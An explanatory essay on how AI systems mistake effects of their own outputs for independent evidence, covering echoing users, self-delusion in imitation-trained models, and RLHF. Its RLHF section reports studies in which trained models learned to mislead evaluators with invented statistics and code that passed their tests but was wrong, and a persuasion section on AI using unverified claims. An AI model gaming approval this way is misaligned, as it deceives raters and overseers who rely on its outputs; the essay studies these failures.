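# When an AI System Mistakes the Effects of Its Own Outputs for Independent Evidence

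## What counts as independent evidence when a system has acted

An AI system in use often learns from data that its own behaviour helped to produce. People rate its answers, customers react to its recommendations, its text ends up in the next training set, and its forecasts change what doctors and banks do. Such data can still be informative, but it is a mistake to treat it as independent of the system, because the effects of the system's own behaviour are then counted as a reason for more confidence.

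Suppose a tenant with no opinion on the matter asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep part of a deposit to repaint a faded wall. The chatbot says no, and the tenant replies that this sounds right. The company behind the chatbot then uses the reply as training data and counts it in favour of the answer. How much the reply should count depends on what the tenant would have written if the chatbot had said yes.

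Companies train models on reactions of this kind. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on which suggestions programmers accept and which they reject. That model handles over 400 million requests a day, and new versions reach users throughout the day. Cursor also uses real users' interactions to train a new version of its coding agent, Composer, every five hours. A programmer may accept a suggestion because the code is right, or because it is already on the screen, looks plausible and takes one keypress to accept.

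### A test for genuine confirmation

An *output* is anything a system emits that can affect what it later observes, such as an answer, prediction, label or action. A *signal* is anything the system later learns from, such as a rating, click, reply or measured outcome. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained model, that gives the probability of each output for each input. In the tenant's case, the policy produced the output "no", and the tenant's reply was the signal.

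A signal's *likelihood ratio* determines how far it should move a belief. This ratio is the probability of the signal if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however often the signal arrives.

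Getting the ratio right requires distinguishing two ways of taking a fact into account. *Conditioning* on a variable means updating on its observed value, while *intervening* on it means treating its value as set by the system itself, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(A = a). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, Cheryl has an occasional potassium deficiency that makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. Someone who sees her eating a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 65%, compared with 12% on a day without a banana. But if Cheryl, who cannot feel the deficiency, decides whether to eat a banana regardless of it, the chance is 26% whether she eats one or not. The deficiency is a *confounder*, a hidden factor that influences both an action and its outcome, and her intervention stops it from influencing whether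 she eats the banana.

A system's own outputs give it no new evidence about the world, because its policy chose them using information the system already had. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) write in *Shaking the foundations* that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Let T be the truth of the matter and Y the signal. With the output held fixed, Y is evidence about T to the extent that P(Y | T, do(output)) varies with T. If the signal would have been less likely had the output been wrong, it is *genuine confirmation*. The part of the signal that the output would have produced whether or not it was right is *output-caused signal*. A tenant's reply of "sounds right" is only output-caused signal if the tenant would have written it whatever the law was.

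### The echoing user

Most real users fall somewhere between independent judge and pure echo, and the arithmetic there is less forgiving than it looks. Take a question with two possible answers. A user judging alone picks the right one 80% of the time. On 70% of occasions, though, the user does no judging and simply echoes the system, whether the system was right or wrong. A right answer then meets with agreement 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94% of the time, and a wrong one 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 76% of the time. A naive learner, one that takes the user for an independent judge, works with quite different numbers:

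| Signal | If the answer is right | If it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, naive model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Agreement, actual | 0.94 | 0.76 | about 1.24 |
| Disagreement, naive model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement, actual | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

After five agreements from users independent of one another, the naive learner goes from even odds to 99.9% confidence, while a learner using the correct likelihood ratio reaches about 74%.

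Disagreement keeps its full strength as evidence even when some users merely echo the system. Only users who judged for themselves can disagree, so the echo rate cancels out of the likelihood ratio. When outputs sway the people who respond to them, an objection is therefore much stronger evidence than a message of agreement.

More data makes the naive learner worse. Suppose the answer is wrong and 100 users respond, about 76 agreeing and 24 disagreeing. The naive learner multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 4 for each of the 52 surplus agreements, and becomes all but certain of the wrong answer. The learner with the right ratios uses the same replies and ends at odds of roughly 27 million to one against it. With these users, most people agree with a wrong answer once the echo rate exceeds 37.5%. The correct learner has to know the echo rate, which can't be inferred from a tally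 of agreements because high agreement can come from echoing users or from a good system and careful users.

Shaw and Nave (2026) came close to measuring these quantities in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In the first of their three experiments, they gave 359 people reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that gave, at random, either the right answer or the tempting one. Those who consulted it adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Adoption therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.16, which is even weaker evidence that an answer was right than in the worked example, while overriding the chatbot had a ratio of about 0.36. An echo rate of 72.5%, with 73% accuracy the rest of the time, would reproduce both adoption rates.

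That fit is loose because the puzzles contained traps, and participants without the chatbot solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. On questions without traps, people might be much better at telling right advice from wrong, or might have less reason to check it at all. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. Weighting each reply by how sure the user sounds would therefore not obviously help.

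AI advice can also suppress users' doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped suspending judgment, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalizing errors brought back some, but far from all, of the "I don't know" answers. A developer who took users' lack of doubt as a good sign would be treating an effect of the output as independent evidence.

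### Expected belief after evidence equals present belief

One symptom of the error is visible without knowing any right answers. Probability theory requires that the belief a reasoner expects to hold after seeing some evidence, averaged over what the evidence might turn out to be, equal the reasoner's present belief. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the rule in a line, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

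P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E)

Anyone who can foresee being more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

The naive learner breaks this rule. At even odds, the echoing user agrees 85% of the time, the average of 94% and 76%. The naive learner moves to 80% on agreement and to 20% on disagreement, so its expected final belief before the user is asked is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%, which is 21 points above its starting belief. The correct learner moves to about 55% on agreement and 20% on disagreement, which averages to exactly 50%. The problem doesn't show up in the naive learner's own model, which predicts agreement only half the time, but it does show up in a record of how often users actually agree.

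He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a measurement for language models. They had a second model rate how confident a system's text sounded at the start and end of its reasoning, then regressed the change on the starting belief. The slope should be zero for a reasoner that follows the rule. Across many models, and on tasks from event forecasting to predicting which papers a conference would accept, beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Answers were less accurate where this tendency was stronger. The slope would also be zero if every belief rose by the same amount, so the score misses that kind of drift.

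Evidence can obey the rule on average and still be unsound. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied the reverse of the echoing user, in which a person states a hunch and the chatbot supplies examples that fit it. Here the hunch corresponds to the output, and the chatbot's example to the signal. If people pick their hunches in proportion to how likely they think them, the examples, averaged over everyone, match what those people expected, so average belief does not change, as the rule requires. But each person keeps receiving examples generated from one hunch and grows more and more sure of it. The examples fail the test stated earlier because, with the hunch held fixed, they do not vary with the truth.

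Batista and Griffiths then ran the experiment on 557 people, who had three rounds to guess the rule behind number sequences beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. It was found by 29.5% of people who saw even-number sequences chosen without regard to their guesses, but by only 5.9% of those who talked to an unmodified GPT-5.1. Confidence in the GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as it did among people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. More people dropped out of the group whose sequences were unrelated to their guesses, which may have inflated its success rate, but the dropout is too small to account for a fivefold gap.

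### When the reports share a source

The 74% in the worked example assumes that the five users are independent. If four of them had copied the fifth, the correct figure would fall back to 55%. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, state the rule: pool the distinct observations underlying the reports, count each once, and ignore how many reports relay it. They then trained two small language models on evidence problems with the correct probabilities as targets. After eight rounds in which new reports only relayed old evidence and quoted the model's own latest estimate, the estimates had moved by about one unit of log-odds on average, roughly the distance between 50% and 73%. Training that explicitly penalised movement on relayed reports and targeted the correct movement on reports of new evidence cut this drift by about nine tenths.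 However, the prompts in this experiment spelled out which report derived from which, which real conversations seldom do.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model what happens when the double counting forms a loop. A group of users each repeatedly measure an unknown quantity, with independent noise. An AI pools their beliefs and broadcasts the result, and each user treats the broadcast as an outside opinion although it already contains that user's own earlier belief. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, every user ends up at the truth. If it is greater than 1, then with probability one no user does. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are slightly over 0.1. The users keep taking new measurements throughout, but the recirculated confidence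 grows faster than the evidence from those measurements. The model leaves out fact-checking and everything the AI learns from sources other than its users, so the threshold is better read as an explanation of the mechanism than as a forecast.

### Three problems that look similar

A developer may have chosen a bad target. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) deals with training on copies, likes and shares. Users copy an answer only if they like it and bother to copy it, so the lack of a copy could mean that they disliked the answer or that they had nowhere to paste it. This gap between what the developer measures and what the developer wants would exist even if no answer ever changed anyone's mind. A perfect target wouldn't prevent echoes either, because a user who echoes the system will still do so when asked exactly the right question, "Is this answer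 true?"

Data also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast a hospital whose patients are getting older with one where an automated triage system has changed who arrives and when. Retraining on recent data makes sense when patients are ageing, but when the model itself has changed the data, retraining may start another cycle of feedback.

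Legitimate influence is harder to separate because the output does cause the signal, but there may be nothing wrong with that, as when a sound argument persuades people or a good treatment cures them. A signal caused by the output can still be correct. The echoing user agrees with 94% of right answers, and the ones the user echoes are just as right as the rest. For learning, the signal is informative only if the same output would have worked less well had it been wrong. Readers' assent to an argument they can check step by step carries information because such an argument fails more often when its conclusion is false, whereas an argument that persuades by fluency alone gets the same assent whether its conclusion is true or false.

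It also matters which claim the signal is supposed to support. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that flag patients likely to be readmitted, after which staff provide care that prevents the readmission. The absence of a readmission is then almost no evidence about whether the patient would have come back without the care, which is what the model was predicting. A learner that takes the outcome at face value will penalize a correct prediction. Loops like this are self-defeating. Others are self-confirming, as when a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, or when a bank charges a risky borrower a higher rate and the rate causes the default. The expected-belief rule needs care in such cases because it applies to a fixed proposition, and the proposition is no longer fixed when a prediction changes its own outcome.

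The output enters the signal at a different point in each of four common loops:

- With human approval, it enters through the rater's beliefs. The rater has read the answer, and perhaps an argument for it, before giving the score towards which the developer trains the model.
- With user reactions, it enters through what the person does next: accepting a suggestion, copying a passage, or writing the kind of follow-up message on which *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models.
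- In self-training, the output is the signal. A model writes the answers or labels from which it or a successor learns, by design or because its text has spread into public data.
- With predictors and agents, it enters through the world. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of house-price algorithms whose estimates influence the prices that later estimates have to predict.

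## Models that treat their own actions as observations

A model can make this mistake even when no rater, user or market is involved. A language model produces text one word at a time, and each new word depends on all the words before it, including those the model has just written. Ortega and colleagues describe how such a model can treat its own output as evidence about the world, an error they call *self-delusion*. The error arises when a developer builds an agent by training a model to predict an expert's actions. Those actions are evidence of things the expert knew that the training data leave out, but the model's copies of them are not.

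### The prize-or-frog game

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Let Θ be the prize's location, A the box opened and O what is inside. A model trains on records of many such games, which list A and O but never Θ. Because the two locations are equally likely, half of the records are "box 1, prize" and half are "box 2, prize".

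The model predicts as well as any predictor could. It gives each box a probability of one half until the expert opens one. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize there with certainty, and it is right, because the expert would have opened box 2 if it held the prize.

Now let the model play in the expert's place. It has no information about Θ, so it samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If it updates on this pick as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

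P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If the coin had landed the other way, it would have assigned probability 1 to box 2. Either way it predicts that the box it opens will contain the prize, but half the time the box contains a frog.

The 1 and the 0 in that formula are values of P(A | Θ), the probability that the expert opens box 1 given where the prize is. They describe the expert, and the expert did not make this pick. A coin toss has the same probability wherever the prize is, so when the model treats its pick as an intervention, the same number stands in both places and cancels:

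P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The same factor drops out of the correct posterior after the box is open, leaving it proportional to P(Θ) P(O | Θ, A), while the deluded posterior is proportional to P(Θ) P(A | Θ) P(O | Θ, A). A model using the correct posterior can infer from a frog in box 1 that the prize is in box 2. Because no expert ever found a frog, the deluded model gives both locations a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule returns no answer.

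Comparing predicted and actual prizes would quickly reveal this error. The expected-belief rule would not, because the model ends up certain of one box in half its games and of the other box in the rest, so its average belief stays at one half.

The nervous system may use a similar intervention. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which keeps the body's own movements from being mistaken for outside events. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

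### Twenty rounds with five arms

Feedback such as the frogs doesn't always cure the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Arm 1, the best of the five, paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best but pulled it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model, which didn't know which arm was best, imitated this expert for twenty rounds, in three runs for each way of treating its own past actions.

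| Past actions treated as | Run 1 settled on | Run 2 settled on | Run 3 settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations (conditioning) | Arm 3 | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Interventions | Arm 1 | Arm 1 | Arm 1 |

In the run that settled on arm 3, the model pulled that arm 19 times and collected five rewards, about as many as a bad arm would give. It kept pulling arm 3 because it counted its own pulls as the expert's. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when that arm is the best one as when another arm is, and a pull without a reward is a third as likely on the best arm as on a bad one. Multiplying these ratios gives 6 × 1/3 = 2, so pulling arm 3 and getting nothing doubles the odds on arm 3 against each of its rivals. A pull that yields a reward multiplies those odds by 18. Either result favors the arm the model just pulled, so early luck largely decides which arm it settles on.

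When the model treats its past pulls as interventions, the factor of 6 disappears, so a failure divides the odds by three and a success triples them. This gives a well-known strategy, Thompson sampling, in which the model draws a hypothesis about the best arm in proportion to its current probability, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. The three runs a side are an illustration and wouldn't establish much alone, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

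### Generated text in the context

For a language model, the hidden variable is what the people who wrote the training text knew but the text doesn't show, such as facts they had looked up or what they intended to say next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must name the author of a research paper, has no information about who wrote it, and guesses "Maxwell". The context now contains a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper. People who write such statements have usually checked them, so a model trained to predict human text treats this one as good evidence and continues writing about Maxwell's paper with increasing confidence.

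Suppose a user supplies words x₁ and x₃ of a text and the model supplied x₂. With θ for the writer's hidden knowledge, the correct posterior is:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

The user's third word counts as evidence, and the model interprets it in light of the second, as one interprets an answer in light of the question. The second word, which the model wrote, adds no factor of its own to the inference about θ. Ordinary next-word prediction does include such a factor, P(x₂ | θ, x₁), because someone with hidden knowledge wrote every word in the training data. Ortega and colleagues add that if enough of a model's text enters a web corpus, retraining on that corpus will only confirm the model's delusions.

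### Teaching the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two kinds of signal. In *factual teaching*, the model predicts something that comes from outside it, such as the contents of a box or a user's message, and the developer scores the prediction against what actually arrives. In *counterfactual teaching*, the model picks an action and the game continues from there. An expert who can see the hidden facts then reveals the right action, and the developer scores the model on the probability it had given to that action. This teaching is counterfactual because the model may not have taken the action the expert reveals.

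In the prize-or-frog game, a model in training opens a box at random and finds a frog about half the time. Factual teaching uses what the model finds to train it to predict a prize with probability one half after its own pick. Counterfactual teaching trains it to keep choosing as the expert would, as far as its information allows. Counterfactual teaching resembles DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels the right action in situations the learner reaches through its own actions. DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but when information is hidden from the learner, training still requires the expert however good the learner gets.

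This method gives the model much more to learn, because it treats a word the model wrote and the same word from a user as different symbols, and the model has to learn the consequences of each. A conversation of three words with two possible values each would have 64 possible histories instead of 8, since either party could have written each word. In a real chat, either party might produce almost any phrase, so the model would need to see each phrase both as its own output and as the user's.

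Recordings of experts can't replace a live expert. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding the prize, but the model in training opens box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2. A developer could look for another recording that starts with box 2, but it will end with a prize, because it comes from a game in which the prize was in box 2. Splicing the two would teach the model the delusion the developer wants to remove. More recordings don't help, since all come from experts who knew where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem whose solution would need explicit hypotheses about what the experts knew.

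### Where the theory applies

Self-delusion requires a hidden confounder. If the model can see where the prize is before it picks, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The effect is also small when observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as when a user asks the model to name a paper's author and pastes in the paper. The problem arises when prompts are ambiguous or give little information. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

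The correction also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the host instead puts the prize in whichever box the player chooses. Picking box 1 then determines where the prize is, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) equals 1, and the inference that was a delusion in the original game is correct. Records of the two games would look identical, even if they listed Θ. A developer therefore needs causal knowledge from another source to tell which of a model's inferences from its own actions are mistaken.

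### Evidence about who is acting

Douglas and colleagues found a related problem in which the hidden variable is the player. In what they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, a model chooses its current action as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones.

In one card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The model trains on players who choose at random, and the developer then asks it for the moves of a *winning* player. The probability that a random player opens with a diamond and wins is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the probability that they open with a heart and win is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So only a third of winners opened with a diamond, and the model opens with a diamond only a third of the time.

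Yet if the model opened with a diamond, it would win every time, because all winners who open that way play two more diamonds. Its prediction about random players is accurate, but by acting on it, the model wins only two thirds of its games when it could win all of them. A bigger model with more data on the same players would do no better.

Training the model on its own successful games does help here. In the first batch of wins, half open with a diamond. After the model is retrained on those wins, two thirds of the next batch open with a diamond, then four fifths, and the odds keep doubling with each round. Douglas and colleagues prove that for finite games of this type, repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some chance.

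The warning that a model retrained on its own text only confirms its delusions doesn't apply to the card game, because the training data also record which sequences won. The game's rules determine this, and the model can't change them. A web page containing the model's guess about Maxwell includes no independent record of whether the guess is right.

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small models. For self-delusion, they used a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied and only the experts knew them. A model trained on expert play learned that the lock opens once someone flips the last switches. After the model was fine-tuned on its own attempts, with the unsuccessful ones labelled as failures, a measure of the gap between its predicted and actual chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still did not know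 the five varying settings, and its rate of opening the lock barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The incoherence experiment used tic-tac-toe against a random opponent. Two rounds of fine-tuning the model on its own games raised its average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. Because incoherence ended higher than it started, the better play is weak evidence for the proposed explanation. The result doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the long run.

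### Do language models over-trust their own text?

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose between two latitudes for a city, then chose again with its first answer either visible in the context or masked with "xx". Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model. A model's own answer is not new evidence, so seeing it should make no difference.

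Across all conditions, the model switched answers in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was masked and in 13.1% when it was visible. When there was no advice, it never switched from a visible answer. Its confidence in that answer exceeded the correct value by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 points when the answer was masked. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their first answer when it was visible.

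Simple copying doesn't explain the result. When experimenters planted a wrong answer in the model's turn on an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. A general resistance to changing answers doesn't explain the result either, because the model overreacted to advice that contradicted its answer. It moved about two and a half times as far as it should have when that answer was masked, and about twice as far when it was visible.

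Self-delusion, as Ortega and colleagues define it, would lead a model to give its own text as much weight as a knowledgeable stranger's. Several experiments find that models give their own text more weight than that. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models a position on a moral question and varied only its supposed source. GPT-4o committed to the position in 91% of cases when the prompt attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap between the self and other-AI attributions was 31 to 74 percentage points in older models and 5 to 27 in newer ones, with GPT-5.4 at the low end. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a Yes or No in a model's own earlier turn also shifts the odds of its answer to an unrelated question, by an amount that depends on the model's size and training.

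*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model corrects a user who says that 1 + 1 is 3, but it often stops without correcting the error when its own reply begins with "The answer is 3". Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, moving a planted error into the model's turn cut the rate of correct final answers by 64.5% on average. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made themselves when the same text came from a user, which is a lower bound on how many they could have caught in their own output. The design also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position, because the model gets a fresh turn to respond when the error is in the user's message.

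Tsui attributes the gap mainly to training data rather than hidden knowledge. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets Tsui examined, the typical example has no correction marker such as "wait" or "however", and the datasets contain almost no examples of an assistant retracting a statement. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap without any further training, so most of these models could recognise the error but needed a prompt to look again.

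A model can treat its own past errors as evidence about what kind of writer produced the text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total as new words came in. They then altered the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the record, the worse the model did on turn 100, even though they scored each update separately from any earlier error in the total. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns when the record had no mistakes, but they still did worse when it had some. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

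It is harder to say how often models rely too heavily on their earlier replies in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations. An AI judge found that the model relied too heavily on earlier replies in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In one example, a user asked for code for one method of plotting data and then for a different method, and the new code included a setting from the old code that broke it. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 of the flagged cases they retested, though some would probably have improved on a second try anyway. The earlier replies were also logged ChatGPT answers that GPT-5.2 had not written, so the experiment shows over-reliance on any text in the assistant's turns, not specifically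 on the model's own text. Replacing each old reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full text.

### Whether training on a model's own attempts helps

Models can tell their own text from other text, which they must do to treat it differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading another model's replies to the same prompts. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed no such difference, as one would expect from Ortega and colleagues' account. Under that account, however, a model should give its own text no weight as evidence, yet the chat models were more certain when reading theirs. Some of that certainty may be harmless, since these models tend to settle on a topic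 before writing the first word, and a model following its own plan has good reason to expect what comes next.

The same study followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through its training. The difference was absent in the base model and appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, so the model did not need to learn from its own attempts to recognize its own text. Reinforcement learning, in which the model did learn from its own attempts, widened the difference and did not make the model less certain when reading its own text.

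Other results are more encouraging. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This could be due to the training or to the removal of the models' earlier reasoning from the context at each turn, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Tsui also found little or no gap in reasoning models. But fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, none of them its own attempts, closed 76% of its gap, which suggests that seeing corrections matters more than whose they are. None of these experiments ran a clean test, which would train one copy of a language model on its own scored attempts and another on someone else's, then show or hide each copy's first answer as Kumaran and colleagues did.

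## Human approval after the rater has been persuaded

Language models also learn from people's opinions of their answers, most often through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Asking a person to rate every answer during training would cost too much, so the reward model does it instead.

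One round of the loop runs as follows:

1. The policy produces an answer, often with an argument for it.
2. A rater reads the answer and comes to a belief about whether it is right.
3. The rater gives a score that reflects this belief.
4. The reward model learns which kinds of answer earn high scores.
5. Training makes those answers more likely, and the next round starts from the new policy.

The rater scores an answer according to what they believe about it, and in step 2 the answer itself changes that belief. The truth affects the score only through the rater's belief, so a wrong answer that is argued well enough to look right gets the same score as a right one.

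The echoing user described earlier agreed without thinking a fixed share of the time. Under RLHF that share can grow, because training favours whatever earned approval, including persuasive wording. Approvals then become more common, but each one is weaker evidence.

### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first controlled test of whether ordinary RLHF has this effect. They used two tasks with known right answers so they could compare approval with correctness. In the first, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In the second, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all its tests (34 on average).

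For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers with arguments attached, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a public website where users pick the better of two models' replies. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people check code. Because people ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The correlation between this reward and a person's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

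New evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs | Highest possible likelihood ratio of an approval |
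|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column follows from the one before it, because an approval's likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the approval rate for wrong outputs when evaluators can approve at most 100% of right ones. With the reward model in the top row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, so a developer would have done better to reverse each of their verdicts.

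Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were consistent and used invented statistics or well-chosen quotations from the passage. The model's programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and wrong programs often passed all the tests an evaluator wrote. In one case, the program written before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set, while the one written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set.

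Wen and colleagues also used the same methods to train models on true correctness, and had evaluators judge the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under ordinary RLHF. On the reading task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because this training didn't improve the arguments. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result; the models became misleading when they could earn the reward by misleading people.

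### Hurried raters and small models

Raters had three minutes to read passages that would take most people about fifteen. The correct answers came from readers who had no time limit and never saw the model's argument, so people can evidently get these questions right under better conditions. The time limit probably made the effect larger than it would be among careful raters.

The time limit can't explain the whole effect, though. It was the same before and after RLHF, and evaluators spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so the averages weren't due to a few gullible people. The reward model that led to the worst verdicts had learned from people who judged without a time limit. Raters are vulnerable whenever checking an answer takes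 longer than they are willing or able to spend, which becomes more likely as models take on harder work.

A more serious limitation is that both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might earn approval by being right more often. None of the later studies discussed here makes a before-and-after comparison like Wen and colleagues' on a frontier model. Persuasion experiments do use frontier models and measure the change in belief directly, but they don't include the training that would follow.

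Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the policy by text with an AI system or a human and rated their agreement again. The table gives the shift compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
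|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13.9 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points |

Raters often have to answer yes or no, so the number of people who switch from opposing to supporting matters. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The conversations also changed behaviour. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity being discussed, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

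Participants could hardly tell when their partner was saying false things. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims, which averaged about 37 per conversation for the AI. Approval that responds to claims in this way is mostly an effect of the AI's own output. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Shorter answers might therefore protect raters, although the experiment did not test this.

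Among the people the researchers reached again after five to ten months, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect RLHF, because raters score an answer within minutes of reading it, and the score stays in the training data after their opinions have drifted back.

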